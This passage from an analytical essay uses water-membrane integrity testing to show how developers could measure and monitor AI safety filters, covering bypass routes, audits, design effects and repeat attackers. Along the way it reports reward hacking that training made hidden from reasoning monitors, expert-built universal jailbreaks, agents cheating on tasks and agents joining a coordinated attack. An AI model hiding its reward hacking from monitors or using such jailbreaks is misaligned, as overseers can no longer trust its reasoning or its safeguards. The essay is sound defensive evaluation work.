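Harmful requests can also be more concentrated on an unfiltered route than in traffic as a whole. If a route carries 0.05% of a service's traffic, and requests on it are ten times as likely to be harmful as requests elsewhere, it carries about 0.5% of the harmful ones. Filter F's bypass could be that size, and an engineer looking only at traffic volumes might well decide it was too small to matter.

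### Credit for what the operator can prove

A membrane's official credit is the lower of the LRV from the challenge test and the highest LRV that the direct integrity test can verify. If the first is 5.5 and the second is 4.5, the EPA's guidance allows a credit of up to 4.5. The challenge test measures how much an intact product can remove, and the integrity test shows how much of that removal the operator can confirm during ordinary operation.

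Under this rule, reverse osmosis membranes get less credit than their test results would support. According to the USC ReWater Center, studies have found that they can remove 6 log of viruses, but regulators usually credit them with 1.5 to 2. The centre says operators can't use the pressure decay test on reverse osmosis systems. Even on coarser membranes, the test can't verify virus removal, because smaller organisms require higher test pressures. Testing for viruses directly every day would be impractical.

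Operators therefore measure a surrogate, usually conductivity (which indicates the water's dissolved salt content) or total organic carbon. Salt ions are roughly a hundred times smaller than viruses, and some pass through even an undamaged membrane. An intact system removes about 97% to 99% of the conductivity, which is 1.5 to 2 log, and the virus credit can't exceed what the operator has measured. Practice also varies between states, and Texas gives reverse osmosis no pathogen credit in projects that turn wastewater into drinking water.

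The low credit errs on the safe side, because the membrane removes more viruses than the operator claims. A more serious weakness is that conductivity barely responds to some important leaks. Suppose an intact membrane lets through 2% of the salt and one virus in a million, and a seal then lets one ten-thousandth of the flow bypass the membrane. By the bypass equation, salt passage rises from 2% to 2.01%, which an operator would be unlikely to notice, while virus passage rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. A credit of 2 log would still be correct after such a leak, but a claim of 6 log would understate virus passage by a factor of a hundred. Fujioka and colleagues also concluded that conductivity was unsuitable for monitoring how well their elements removed bacteria.

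Better surrogates close some of the gap. Seacord, Assouline and colleagues (2023), in *New Techniques, Tools, and Validation Protocols for Achieving Log Removal Credit*, tested several at three full-scale plants and in pilot systems. Substances already in the water, such as sulphate and strontium, could demonstrate about 3 log of removal in practice. Their concentrations in the feed water were too low, relative to the instruments' detection limits in the clean water, to show more. Regulators have accepted this approach for several projects in Southern California.

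Seacord and colleagues obtained 3 to 5 log with conductivity profiling, in which the operator measures the conductivity of the clean water from each pressure vessel separately, so a leaking vessel stands out from its neighbours. They then calculate how much of the salt came through a leak and how much diffused through sound membrane. They describe the method as promising but in need of further study.

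The credit rule would suit safety filters well. Filter F's challenge test supports at most 3.0 log. If its operator can verify only 2 log in service, the operator can defend a claim of only 2 log from day to day, whatever the laboratory result.

### A surrogate that training can break

AI developers rely on surrogates too, and training can break the link between a surrogate and the hazard. One surrogate is a model's written reasoning, which developers can search for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended).

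Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common during the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. A developer counting those words would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks as a whole increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

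In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about level. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop, although it comes from only two runs.

Conductivity is a poor surrogate for viruses, but its weakness is stable because measuring salt does not change how it passes through a membrane. A model's reasoning can change once training rewards or penalises it, and the surrogate may then improve while the hazard gets worse. A filter's daily test prompts can fail in the same way if the developer trains the filter on them.

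### Where a filter's bypasses might be

Few cases of harmful traffic bypassing an AI filter have been documented. The clearest is the test in which two text-only filters never received the images they were supposed to check. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but in that case the filter probably received the harmful traffic and misclassified it, since Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier. A new classifier would not have helped in the image test unless it was also set up to receive the images.

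Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has separate sections for coverage evaluations and adversarial robustness. This makes sense because a filter that withstands every attempt to trick it still offers no protection on a route it doesn't cover.

The routes most worth checking follow from how companies build these services:

| Possible route | How harmful material avoids the filter | How to check |
|---|---|---|
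| Unfiltered endpoint | An old interface, a batch service or an internal tool calls the model directly | Send a test item through every interface that can reach the model |
| File type | The filter reads text, but the request arrives as an image, a recording or a document | Put the same test item into every format the service accepts |
| Language | The filter receives the text but cannot judge it | Send matched harmful and harmless items in each language |
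| Tool call | The model reads a web page after the filter has checked the user's message, or acts through another program | Plant a test item in a page and in an action that the developer controls |
| Overload | The service lets requests through when the filter is slow to respond | Send test items at peak load |

Languages that the filter handles poorly are a borderline case. The text does reach the filter, so strictly this is a very high miss rate and not a bypass. The total passage is about the same either way, but fixing a language problem requires training data, while fixing an unfiltered endpoint requires an engineer to connect the filter.

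The simplest test item is a harmless phrase that the developer has set the filter to always block. Antivirus makers have long done this with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that their products detect as if it were a virus. Similarly, water engineers add a harmless marker to the feed and measure how much comes through, a method the EPA compares to a small challenge test.

If the test phrase comes through, the developer has found a route with no working filter. If the filter blocks it, the route is connected to the filter, but the developer still needs real harmful prompts to measure how well the filter recognises harm. The test item must also take the same form as the material of concern. A typed phrase can't reveal an unfiltered image route, just as a pressure test can't reveal a small hole if the pressure is too low.

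The developer is more likely to find an unfiltered route by testing every route than by choosing routes at random. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Integrity Testing of Water Filtration Membrane Systems* (2025) advises that testing smaller portions of a membrane system makes it easier to detect defects. Suppose Filter F's service has 200 routes that carry equal amounts of harmful traffic, and one of them is unfiltered, which accounts for the 0.5% bypass. If the developer sends 300 test items along randomly chosen routes, there is a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that none of them takes the unfiltered route. Sending one item along each route would find it with only 200 items.

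This works only for routes that are always unfiltered and that the developer knows about. A fault that appears at random under heavy load requires repeated tests. By the rule of three, the developer needs 600 clean items to show that less than 0.5% of traffic gets past the filter this way, and 3,000 to show that less than 0.1% does. A forgotten endpoint won't be on the developer's list of routes. The best way to find one is to trace everything that has permission to call the model.

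Test items also can't reveal harm that is assembled elsewhere, such as the software exploits a weaker model built from Claude Fable 5.1's harmless-looking answers.

### Daily tests and continuous monitoring

Filters need checking after launch as well as before, because new bypasses can appear when a membrane plant's seals wear out or engineers add endpoints to an AI system. Membrane plant operators normally have to run a direct integrity test on every unit at least once each day it operates. If the result exceeds the control limit, which is the worst result consistent with the credited removal, the operator must take the unit out of service until it passes a new test.

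A state may allow less frequent testing where a plant has a good record or other safeguards. One safeguard in the EPA's guidance is a storage tank that holds the treated water for at least as long as the interval between tests, so the operator can deal with a leak before anyone drinks the water. An AI company could likewise hold the answers from large batches of work until the day's check had passed, but it couldn't do this for a live conversation.

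Most direct tests require the operator to stop the unit, so between tests the operator monitors it indirectly by continuously measuring a property of the treated water that should change if the membrane leaks. This property is usually turbidity, measured in NTU. The operator must take a reading from each unit at least every 15 minutes, and two consecutive readings above 0.15 NTU trigger an immediate direct integrity test. Each month the operator reports to the state every test triggered this way and what the plant did in response.

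Turbidity is too crude for a challenge test, but here its only job is to trigger a better test.

A filter's operator could divide the work in the same way. For continuous monitoring, one useful check is to compare the number of answers the model gives on each route with the number of decisions the filter records. If the model gave 50,000 answers and the filter recorded 49,750 decisions, then 250 answers went out unchecked. This check takes little effort, covers all traffic and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is harmful. The count of answers must come from the model's own servers, because if the filter's software supplies both counts, they will always match.

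The share of traffic that the filter flags is another possible signal. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a filter on a route with 10,000 requests a day would flag about five, and a day with no flags would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the route gets only about 100 requests every 15 minutes, so most 15-minute periods would have no flags even if the filter were working perfectly. The operator would have to wait about a day to learn much from this signal. A fall in flags could also mean that users had sent fewer suspicious requests, so the operator should run a round of test items before drawing a conclusion.

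The number of test items determines how much removal the daily check can verify. If Filter F's operator sends 300 items a day, spread across routes in the same proportions as harmful traffic, a clean day gives an upper bound of 1% on the share that bypasses the filter, or 2.0 log. Under the membrane rule, Filter F's credit would also be 2.0 log. But the check would have a 78% chance of catching the existing bypass on the first day and a 95% chance within two days.

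Just as a water plant shuts down a membrane unit, an AI company would disable the affected route until it had repaired and retested it. This will probably meet more resistance at an AI company than in a water plant, where other units can usually make up the flow. Customers who depend on one interface may have no substitute. Before a test fails, the company should therefore set the limit and decide who has the authority to enforce it.

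### Auditing what the filter passed

Test items can locate a gap, but finding out how much real harm went through it requires examining a sample of the outputs that reached users.

Suppose that a service delivered 1,000,000 outputs in a month and reviewers examined a random 10,000 of them. They found 2 harmful ones. The residual harm rate is 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%, which implies about 200 harmful outputs in the full million. During the same month the filter blocked 1,800 items that the reviewers agreed were harmful. There were therefore about 2,000 harmful items in all, and the estimated miss rate is:

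200 ÷ (200 + 1,800) = 10%

Despite the low residual harm rate, the filter achieved only about 1 log as a barrier.

The 10% estimate is also very uncertain. When a sample contains two harmful outputs, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.24 to 7.2. Across the million outputs, that is 24 to 720 harmful ones, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. To estimate the number of harmful outputs to within about 20%, the reviewers would need to find about 100 of them, which means reading half a million outputs. At a minute each, that would take more than 8,000 hours.

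A second classifier can reduce the work. Suppose it ranks all the delivered outputs by how suspicious they look, and reviewers read the top 10,000 and find 150 harmful ones. They then read a random 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, those 990,000 could contain about 300 harmful outputs. The total is therefore between 150 and about 450, and the miss rate is between 8% and 20%. This narrows the interval considerably for twice as much reading. It helps much less if the second classifier tends to miss the same harmful outputs as the filter, since most of the misses would then be among the outputs it ranked low.

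Several practical choices can bias an audit:

- If the reviewers draw their sample from the filter's own records, they will never see anything that bypassed it. The sample has to come from what users received.
- If a filter blocks requests before the model answers, some of the blocked requests are ones the model would have refused anyway. Suppose that applied to half of the 1,800. The filter would then have prevented only 900 harmful outputs, and the miss rate would be 18%.
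- If a customer's contract prevents the company from keeping its traffic, the published rate does not cover that customer.

Despite these problems, an audit is the only check described here that counts bypasses and misses together as they occur in real use. The challenge test and the audit should roughly agree once the developer allows for bypass. If an audit of Filter F's service found a miss rate of 10% when the test and the known bypass predicted at most 0.6%, the likely explanations would be an undiscovered route around the filter or requests unlike the test prompts.

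### Prevalence rates on video and social platforms

Large video and social media platforms have more experience with this kind of audit than AI companies do. Google's *Transparency Report* gives YouTube's violative view rate, the estimated share of video views in a quarter that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. YouTube samples views and sends the viewed videos to reviewers, who decide which ones break the rules. Because the sample consists of views, the more often people watch a video, the more it counts toward the rate.

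When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. That was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. If the range is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, YouTube would have had to sample about 650,000 views.

The violative view rate is a residual harm rate, so it doesn't measure what share of rule-breaking videos YouTube catches. In the same announcement, YouTube reported that its automated systems detected 94% of the violating content. That total can't include videos that neither the software nor any person ever noticed, so the 94% isn't a rejection rate.

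Counts of removed material are even harder to interpret. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. A higher count in the next period could mean that YouTube got better at finding such videos, people uploaded more of them, or the rules became stricter. Readers face the same problem when an AI company reports only how many requests it blocked.

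Platform reports also appear too late to help anyone stop a leak. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the first on a new half-yearly schedule, came out in March 2026 and included its enforcement report for the second half of 2025, so a problem that began in July might not have appeared in the published figures for eight months. Outsiders can use these reports to follow a company's record over time, but the company needs daily figures to act on.

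Changes in what counts as a violation can interrupt even that record. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling early in 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate to the new policy. The rate could rise without the videos getting any worse, because some that had been acceptable now counted as violations. AI companies also revise their usage policies, and when they do, they can have reviewers judge one period's sample under both the old and new rules and publish both rates.

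## Measuring how unevenly misses are spread across prompts

Every bound so far on Filter F's miss rate assumes that its 3,000 clean results are independent trials. But they came from only 300 prompts, and ten answers to the same prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

### Ten answers to one prompt

An AI model picks each word of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The per-prompt harm probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. For Filter F, it is the chance that the answer is harmful and gets past the filter.

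For any one prompt, the answers are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. But the developer doesn't know each prompt's harm probability. Across the whole test, a harmful first answer is therefore evidence that the prompt's harm probability is high, which makes a harmful second answer to the same prompt more likely.

The comparison with a membrane first fails here. A laboratory can pool organisms of one kind because they all have about the same chance of getting through the membrane, but prompts can have very different chances of getting through a filter.

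Each of the three filters below has an average miss rate of 0.1%, and each takes Filter F's test of 300 prompts with ten answers per prompt:

| Prompts that can cause a miss | Harm probability of those prompts | Average miss rate | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 74% |

A clean result is good evidence against a filter of the first kind but almost none against the last, which would pass the test three times out of four even though some prompts get through it every time.

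### What 10,000 answers per prompt reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly misses are spread across real prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful questions from a public collection, none of which used a jailbreak, and put them to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first took one "greedy" answer to each question, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each question and had another AI model grade them.

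| Model | Developer | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of questions with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232, and for Olmo-3-7B it rose from 1 to 56. The ranking of the models also depended on how many answers the researchers sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per question, and to more after that. This would happen if Qwen's harmful answers were concentrated in fewer questions, each with a higher probability of a harmful answer.

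Many of the questions in the last column may be very unlikely to produce a harmful answer on any one try, so the column is not a harm rate. A question with a one in 10,000 chance of harm per try has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. In a test with ten answers per prompt, like Filter F's, such a question would produce a harmful answer in about one of every 1,000 tests.

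Grading errors could also inflate these figures. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Only 17.9% of questions were flagged for Olmo, so the false-positive rate on its answers can't have been much above one in 50,000, assuming it was similar across questions. The same rate would explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But the models phrase their refusals differently, so the grader may have made more errors on some models than on others.

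### Estimating a rare probability by reweighting

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure such small probabilities. If a question has a harm probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an established method for estimating how often rare events happen. They sample from a second version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then give each answer a smaller weight to correct for this.

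They can calculate the correction because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer. Call the probability of answer x P(x) in the tested model and Q(x) in the second version. The estimate from k answers is:

estimate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the grader judges the answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ sums over all k answers. If the second version gives a particular harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the tested model does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer.

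Suppose that only two harmful answers to a question are possible, A and B, and that the researchers take 500 samples from the second version:

| Answer | P(x) | Q(x) | Weight, P(x) ÷ Q(x) | Expected number in 500 | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00006 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 60 | 0.00006 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.00004 |
| All harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.87 | Not needed | 435 | 0 |

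The contributions add up to 0.0001, the correct harm probability. The estimate varies from run to run because answer B is rare but has a large weight. If B appeared twice instead of five times, the estimate would fall to 0.000076. Real models have a huge number of possible harmful answers with very uneven weights, which limits how much sampling the method can save.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but that comparison covers only questions for which plain sampling found at least one harmful answer. Their method also produces estimates as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 plain samples are too few to confirm.

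The researchers needed full access to each model's weights. A company could run the method on its own models, but outsiders generally couldn't run it on a closed one.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had another model, xAI's Grok-3, rewrite each question in 25 ways that kept the meaning. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four questions related to biosecurity, which left 309. None of the rewrites tried to get around the models' safeguards, yet many changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

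One prompt was a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The worst-rewrite figures are the highest of 25 estimates, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewrite. They don't seem to be errors in the method, though, because plain sampling from the worst rewrites also produced harmful answers, and took far fewer samples to do so than with the original wording.

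Testing one wording therefore provides little assurance about other wordings of the same request. Ten answers to one wording give a fairly good estimate of how often the filter misses it, but a user who has never seen the test will probably choose a different one. Someone who deliberately searches for a wording that gets past the filter will do better than 25 ordinary rewrites.

These results can't be carried over to the leading commercial systems. The five models are small, don't reason before answering, and were tested only on single questions with no filter in front of them. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between them, since Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are nearly the same size but ended up at 74.0% and 17.9%. A frontier model behind a good filter might give at least one harmful answer in 10,000 for very few questions, or for many. But its answers to one prompt would still share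 a harm probability, so its developer would have to decide how much weight to give ten of them.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard way to make that decision. Ten people in one household tend to give similar answers, so their answers provide less information than those of ten people in different households. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an average.

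Let m be the number of answers per prompt and v the variance of a single result. Let r be the correlation between two results from the same prompt, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the sum of m results is m variances plus the covariances of m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to rv:

variance of the sum = mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent results would have a variance of mv, so:

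design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. The more the harm probability varies between prompts, the higher r is. In the table of three filters that all miss 0.1%, r is 0 for the first, about 0.1 for the second and 1 for the third.

Filter F was tested on ten answers per prompt. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent trials. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.55%.

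| Assumed r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 366 | 0.82% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 300 | 1.0% | 2.0 |

The design effect describes variances, so using it to adjust the rule of three is an approximation. A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose all of Filter F's misses come from a few bad prompts, each with a harm probability of 50%, which makes r about 0.5. Ten answers to a bad prompt would include at least one miss 99.9% of the time. Seeing no misses across 300 prompts therefore means at most about 1% of prompts are bad, and since half the answers to a bad prompt are misses, the overall miss rate is at most about 0.5%.

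Harmful requests can also bypass the filter. With 0.5% going around it and up to 0.55% of the rest getting through it, total passage could be as high as 1.05%, a log reduction of 2.0. The earlier figure, which assumed independence, was 0.6%.

Taking more answers per prompt hardly helps. With r at 0.5, a prompt can never count as more than two independent trials. A hundred answers to each of the 300 prompts would make 30,000 trials with an effective sample size of only 594, while one answer to each of 3,000 unrelated prompts would have an effective sample size of 3,000.

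The 0.5 is an assumption that Filter F's results can't test. To estimate r, the developer would need to see whether misses tend to fall on the same prompts, and there were no misses. The developer could make the filter more lenient until some misses appear and estimate r from those, although r may differ at the normal threshold. The developer could also assume the worst case, r = 1, which means counting prompts instead of answers and gives a bound of 1%.

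Some filter designs also come close to the worst case. A filter that reads only the prompt normally makes the same decision every time it receives the same text, so ten answers to one prompt test that decision only once. A filter that reads the model's answers receives different text each time, so its r could be lower.

### Clustering in ordinary AI evaluations

The same problem affects tests of what AI models can do, where developers can measure it because those tests produce plenty of failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a margin of error calculated from pooled answers is wrong if several of them answer the same question. He recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the margin from those averages. For questions in related groups, he uses clustered standard errors, which allow for the correlation within each group.

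The clustered margin for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one on a reading test in which several questions share a passage. The test would have needed about nine times as much data to be as precise as the ordinary margin implied. The clustered margin was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, and with ten versions of each problem, r is about 0.28.

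Miller's method doesn't help with a test that has no failures, because the clustered margin is then also zero. It can be used when there are some failures, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, argues that the statistics have existed for decades and only a ready-made tool was missing. It also notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

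### Uneven removal in water treatment

A membrane's performance can be uneven too, mostly from one period to another. Averaging LRVs is as misleading for successive runs as it is for two membrane elements side by side. Runs of 5 log and 1 log, with the same flow and the same feed, average 3 log, but about one organism in 20 passes overall. This is an effective log removal of only 1.3:

effective LRV = −log₁₀(average share that passes)

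Averaging LRVs overstates performance unless every run performs equally well. The average LRV corresponds to the geometric mean of the shares of organisms that pass, but the number of organisms in the treated water depends on the arithmetic mean, which is larger whenever the shares differ.

A short failure can therefore let through more organisms than months of good treatment. If a plant achieves 4 log on 364 days of the year and 1 log on the other day, its average LRV is 3.99. The bad day accounts for 73% of the organisms that get through that year, assuming the feed is the same every day.

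In 2020, Schmidt, Anderson and Emelko published a paper on this point in *Water Research*, and a dispute followed over how new the point was and where it applies. Smeets, Hijnen and Petterson (2020), in *Comment on: Describing water treatment process performance*, called it "common knowledge" and cited publications going back to 2002 on how periods of poor performance can account for most of the risk to consumers. Earlier work supports them on this, since *Characterization of drinking water treatment for virus risk assessment* (2009) had already warned that average virus reduction was not enough to assess risk, and offered three models for estimating how much the reduction varies.

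Smeets and colleagues' more important objection is that the original paper applied the effective LRV to values from separate published studies, done at different scales and under different conditions. They argue that such values don't represent how performance varies at any single plant. They accept the effective LRV for one treatment process over time, or for units running in parallel. The original authors responded in *Reply to Comment on "Describing water treatment process performance"* (2020).

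Burke and colleagues report an average virus removal of 4.9 log for reverse osmosis, based on 15 values, the lowest of which was 1.0. If each value described one fifteenth of a single plant's water, the lowest alone would limit the plant to 2.2 log. But no plant's water is divided this way, and one poor result in one study is no reason to expect every plant to perform so badly. Smeets and colleagues seem right about pooled studies, although for the same reason the 4.9 average doesn't predict what a particular plant will achieve.

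The effective LRV is the right way for an AI company to summarize one filter's performance across the subjects or weeks in its traffic, with each weighted by its number of harmful requests. Suppose a filter achieves 3 log on 90% of harmful requests and 1 log on the other 10%. The weighted average of the log values is 2.8, but about 1.1% of harmful requests get through, which is an effective LRV of 2.0. Neither average would make sense for combining results from several companies' filters.

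The design effect also applies to the clumps of viruses that Burke and colleagues warn about. If the viruses clump in tens, r is 1, and ten million of them provide only as much information as a million separate ones. A laboratory can make up for that by adding ten times as many viruses to the feed, but a filter's developer would have to find ten times as many prompts.

### Two recent tests of frontier models

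Two tests from late 2026 show how clustered failures can be in current models. Both use the kind of repeated trials that Filter F's developer relied on, though neither measures a safety filter.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers in a row on each of the four versions, 16 in total, the average fell to 86%.

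The fall would have been much steeper if the errors had been independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, four tries at the same question would have given both right and wrong answers about 8.5% of the time. The actual figure was 0.4%, so it got nearly every question either right all four times or wrong all four times. This corresponds to an r of about 0.95. The same calculation gives roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for the other four models.

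If answers to harmful prompts behave similarly, the r of 0.5 assumed for Filter F is too optimistic. An r of 0.8 would raise the filter's upper bound to 0.82%. But harmful answers may behave differently from these errors, which were made on easy questions. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, which could make the errors more or less clustered than in ordinary use.

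Results for different versions of a question were much less alike. Among the 12 most consistent models, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. Kelly and colleagues conclude that failing one version only weakly predicts failing the others, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that rewording can change the result completely. A developer running 3,000 trials would therefore get more information from rewording requests than from repeating them. Ten versions of each of 300 requests, with an r of 0.2, would have an effective sample size of 1,071, compared with 366 for ten answers to a single wording of each request at an r of 0.8.

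The models also tended to fail the same versions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A second filter may help less than it appears to if it misses the same prompts as the first.

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The scores range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each is an average over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

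Very different behaviour can produce the same average over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% could mean that it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the rest. In the second case, a business whose work resembled either of those two scenarios would see cheating much more often than the score suggests.

Running each scenario more times would improve the estimate for that scenario but would do little to show how the model behaves on other tasks. Even if a model never cheated in any run of the 25 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it cheats would be about 11%, assuming Gray Swan's scenarios are a random sample of such tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

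Even a small correlation matters when the clusters are large. Gray Swan also runs public contests to break AI models, and reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, about 1,260 per person. If r were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 14, and the attempts would carry as much information as roughly 420,000 independent ones. The success rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per person, since 2.8% of the attempts succeeded but 26% of the people succeeded at least once.

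## Allowing for attackers who repeat and share what works

Prompts differ in how often they get past a filter even when nobody is trying to beat it. Attackers make this worse by searching for prompts that work and sharing them. The membrane comparison fails here a second time, because bacteria don't search for a leaking seal or share its location.

### How attackers change the mix

A miss rate holds for one mix of inputs. Suppose Filter F always misses 1 wording in 1,000 and always blocks the rest. If harmful requests are spread evenly over the wordings, its miss rate is 0.1%. Now suppose people learn one of the missed wordings and use it for a share s of all harmful requests:

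miss rate = s + (1 − s) × 0.1%

The miss rate is 1.1% if s is 1%, and 10.1% if s is 10%. At 10%, the filter's LRV has fallen from 3.0 to 1.0, even though the filter hasn't changed. The original test result is still correct for the original mix, but the mix has changed.

A July 2026 test shows how much the success of attacks depends on who is attacking. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose 500 more combinations of the same techniques. They counted the universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity.

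Against Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. The figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.8% and 46%. Both sets of attacks used the same techniques against the same safeguards, so the expert's choices alone raised the rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Only one expert took part, and another might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

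In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether engineers could measure security as they measure reliability, by how often a system fails in use. A reliability figure assumes a stable pattern of use. They expected that security would never have one, because attackers abandon approaches that fail and invent new ones to suit the particular system. They were less sure how much this mattered in practice, since unexpected inputs also arise naturally, and the two kinds may look much the same to a system's owner.

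### What copying does to the daily count

With 10,000 harmful requests a day and a miss rate of 0.1%, Filter F misses an average of 10 a day, whether or not the requests are independent. But when attackers copy what works, the misses are distributed differently over time.

If a day's 10,000 requests are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the variance of the daily count of misses is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 10, and the standard deviation is about 3. Most days have between 4 and 16 misses. If all 10,000 requests are instead copies of one attempt with the same 0.1% chance, the count is either 0 or 10,000. Its variance is 10,000² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 100,000, and the standard deviation is 316. The variance is 10,000 times larger than for independent requests, which matches the design effect of 10,000.

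| Harmful requests in one day | Average misses | Standard deviation | Days with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate attempts | 10 | 3 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 attempts, each copied 100 times | 10 | 32 | 90% |
| 1 attempt, copied 10,000 times | 10 | 316 | 99.9% |

In the last case, Filter F would have a 69% chance of going a year without a miss. Its operator might reasonably conclude that the filter was nearly perfect, until a day when all 10,000 harmful requests got through. If attackers copy each other, a clean record in service is therefore weak evidence that a filter is reliable.

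AI agents can also copy one another. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined a single attack, so their misconduct was not 700 separate events.

The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that people choose what to copy without knowing whether it works. Real attackers copy the requests that succeed and drop the ones that fail, which raises the average number of misses as well as the spread. If a tenth of Filter F's harmful requests used a wording that always worked, the filter would miss about 1,009 requests a day instead of 10.

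### Anthropic's two measurements

Anthropic has published two large tests of its classifiers that used red-teaming, where the developer invites people to attack a system and pays them for what they find. It reported robustness in different units for each test.

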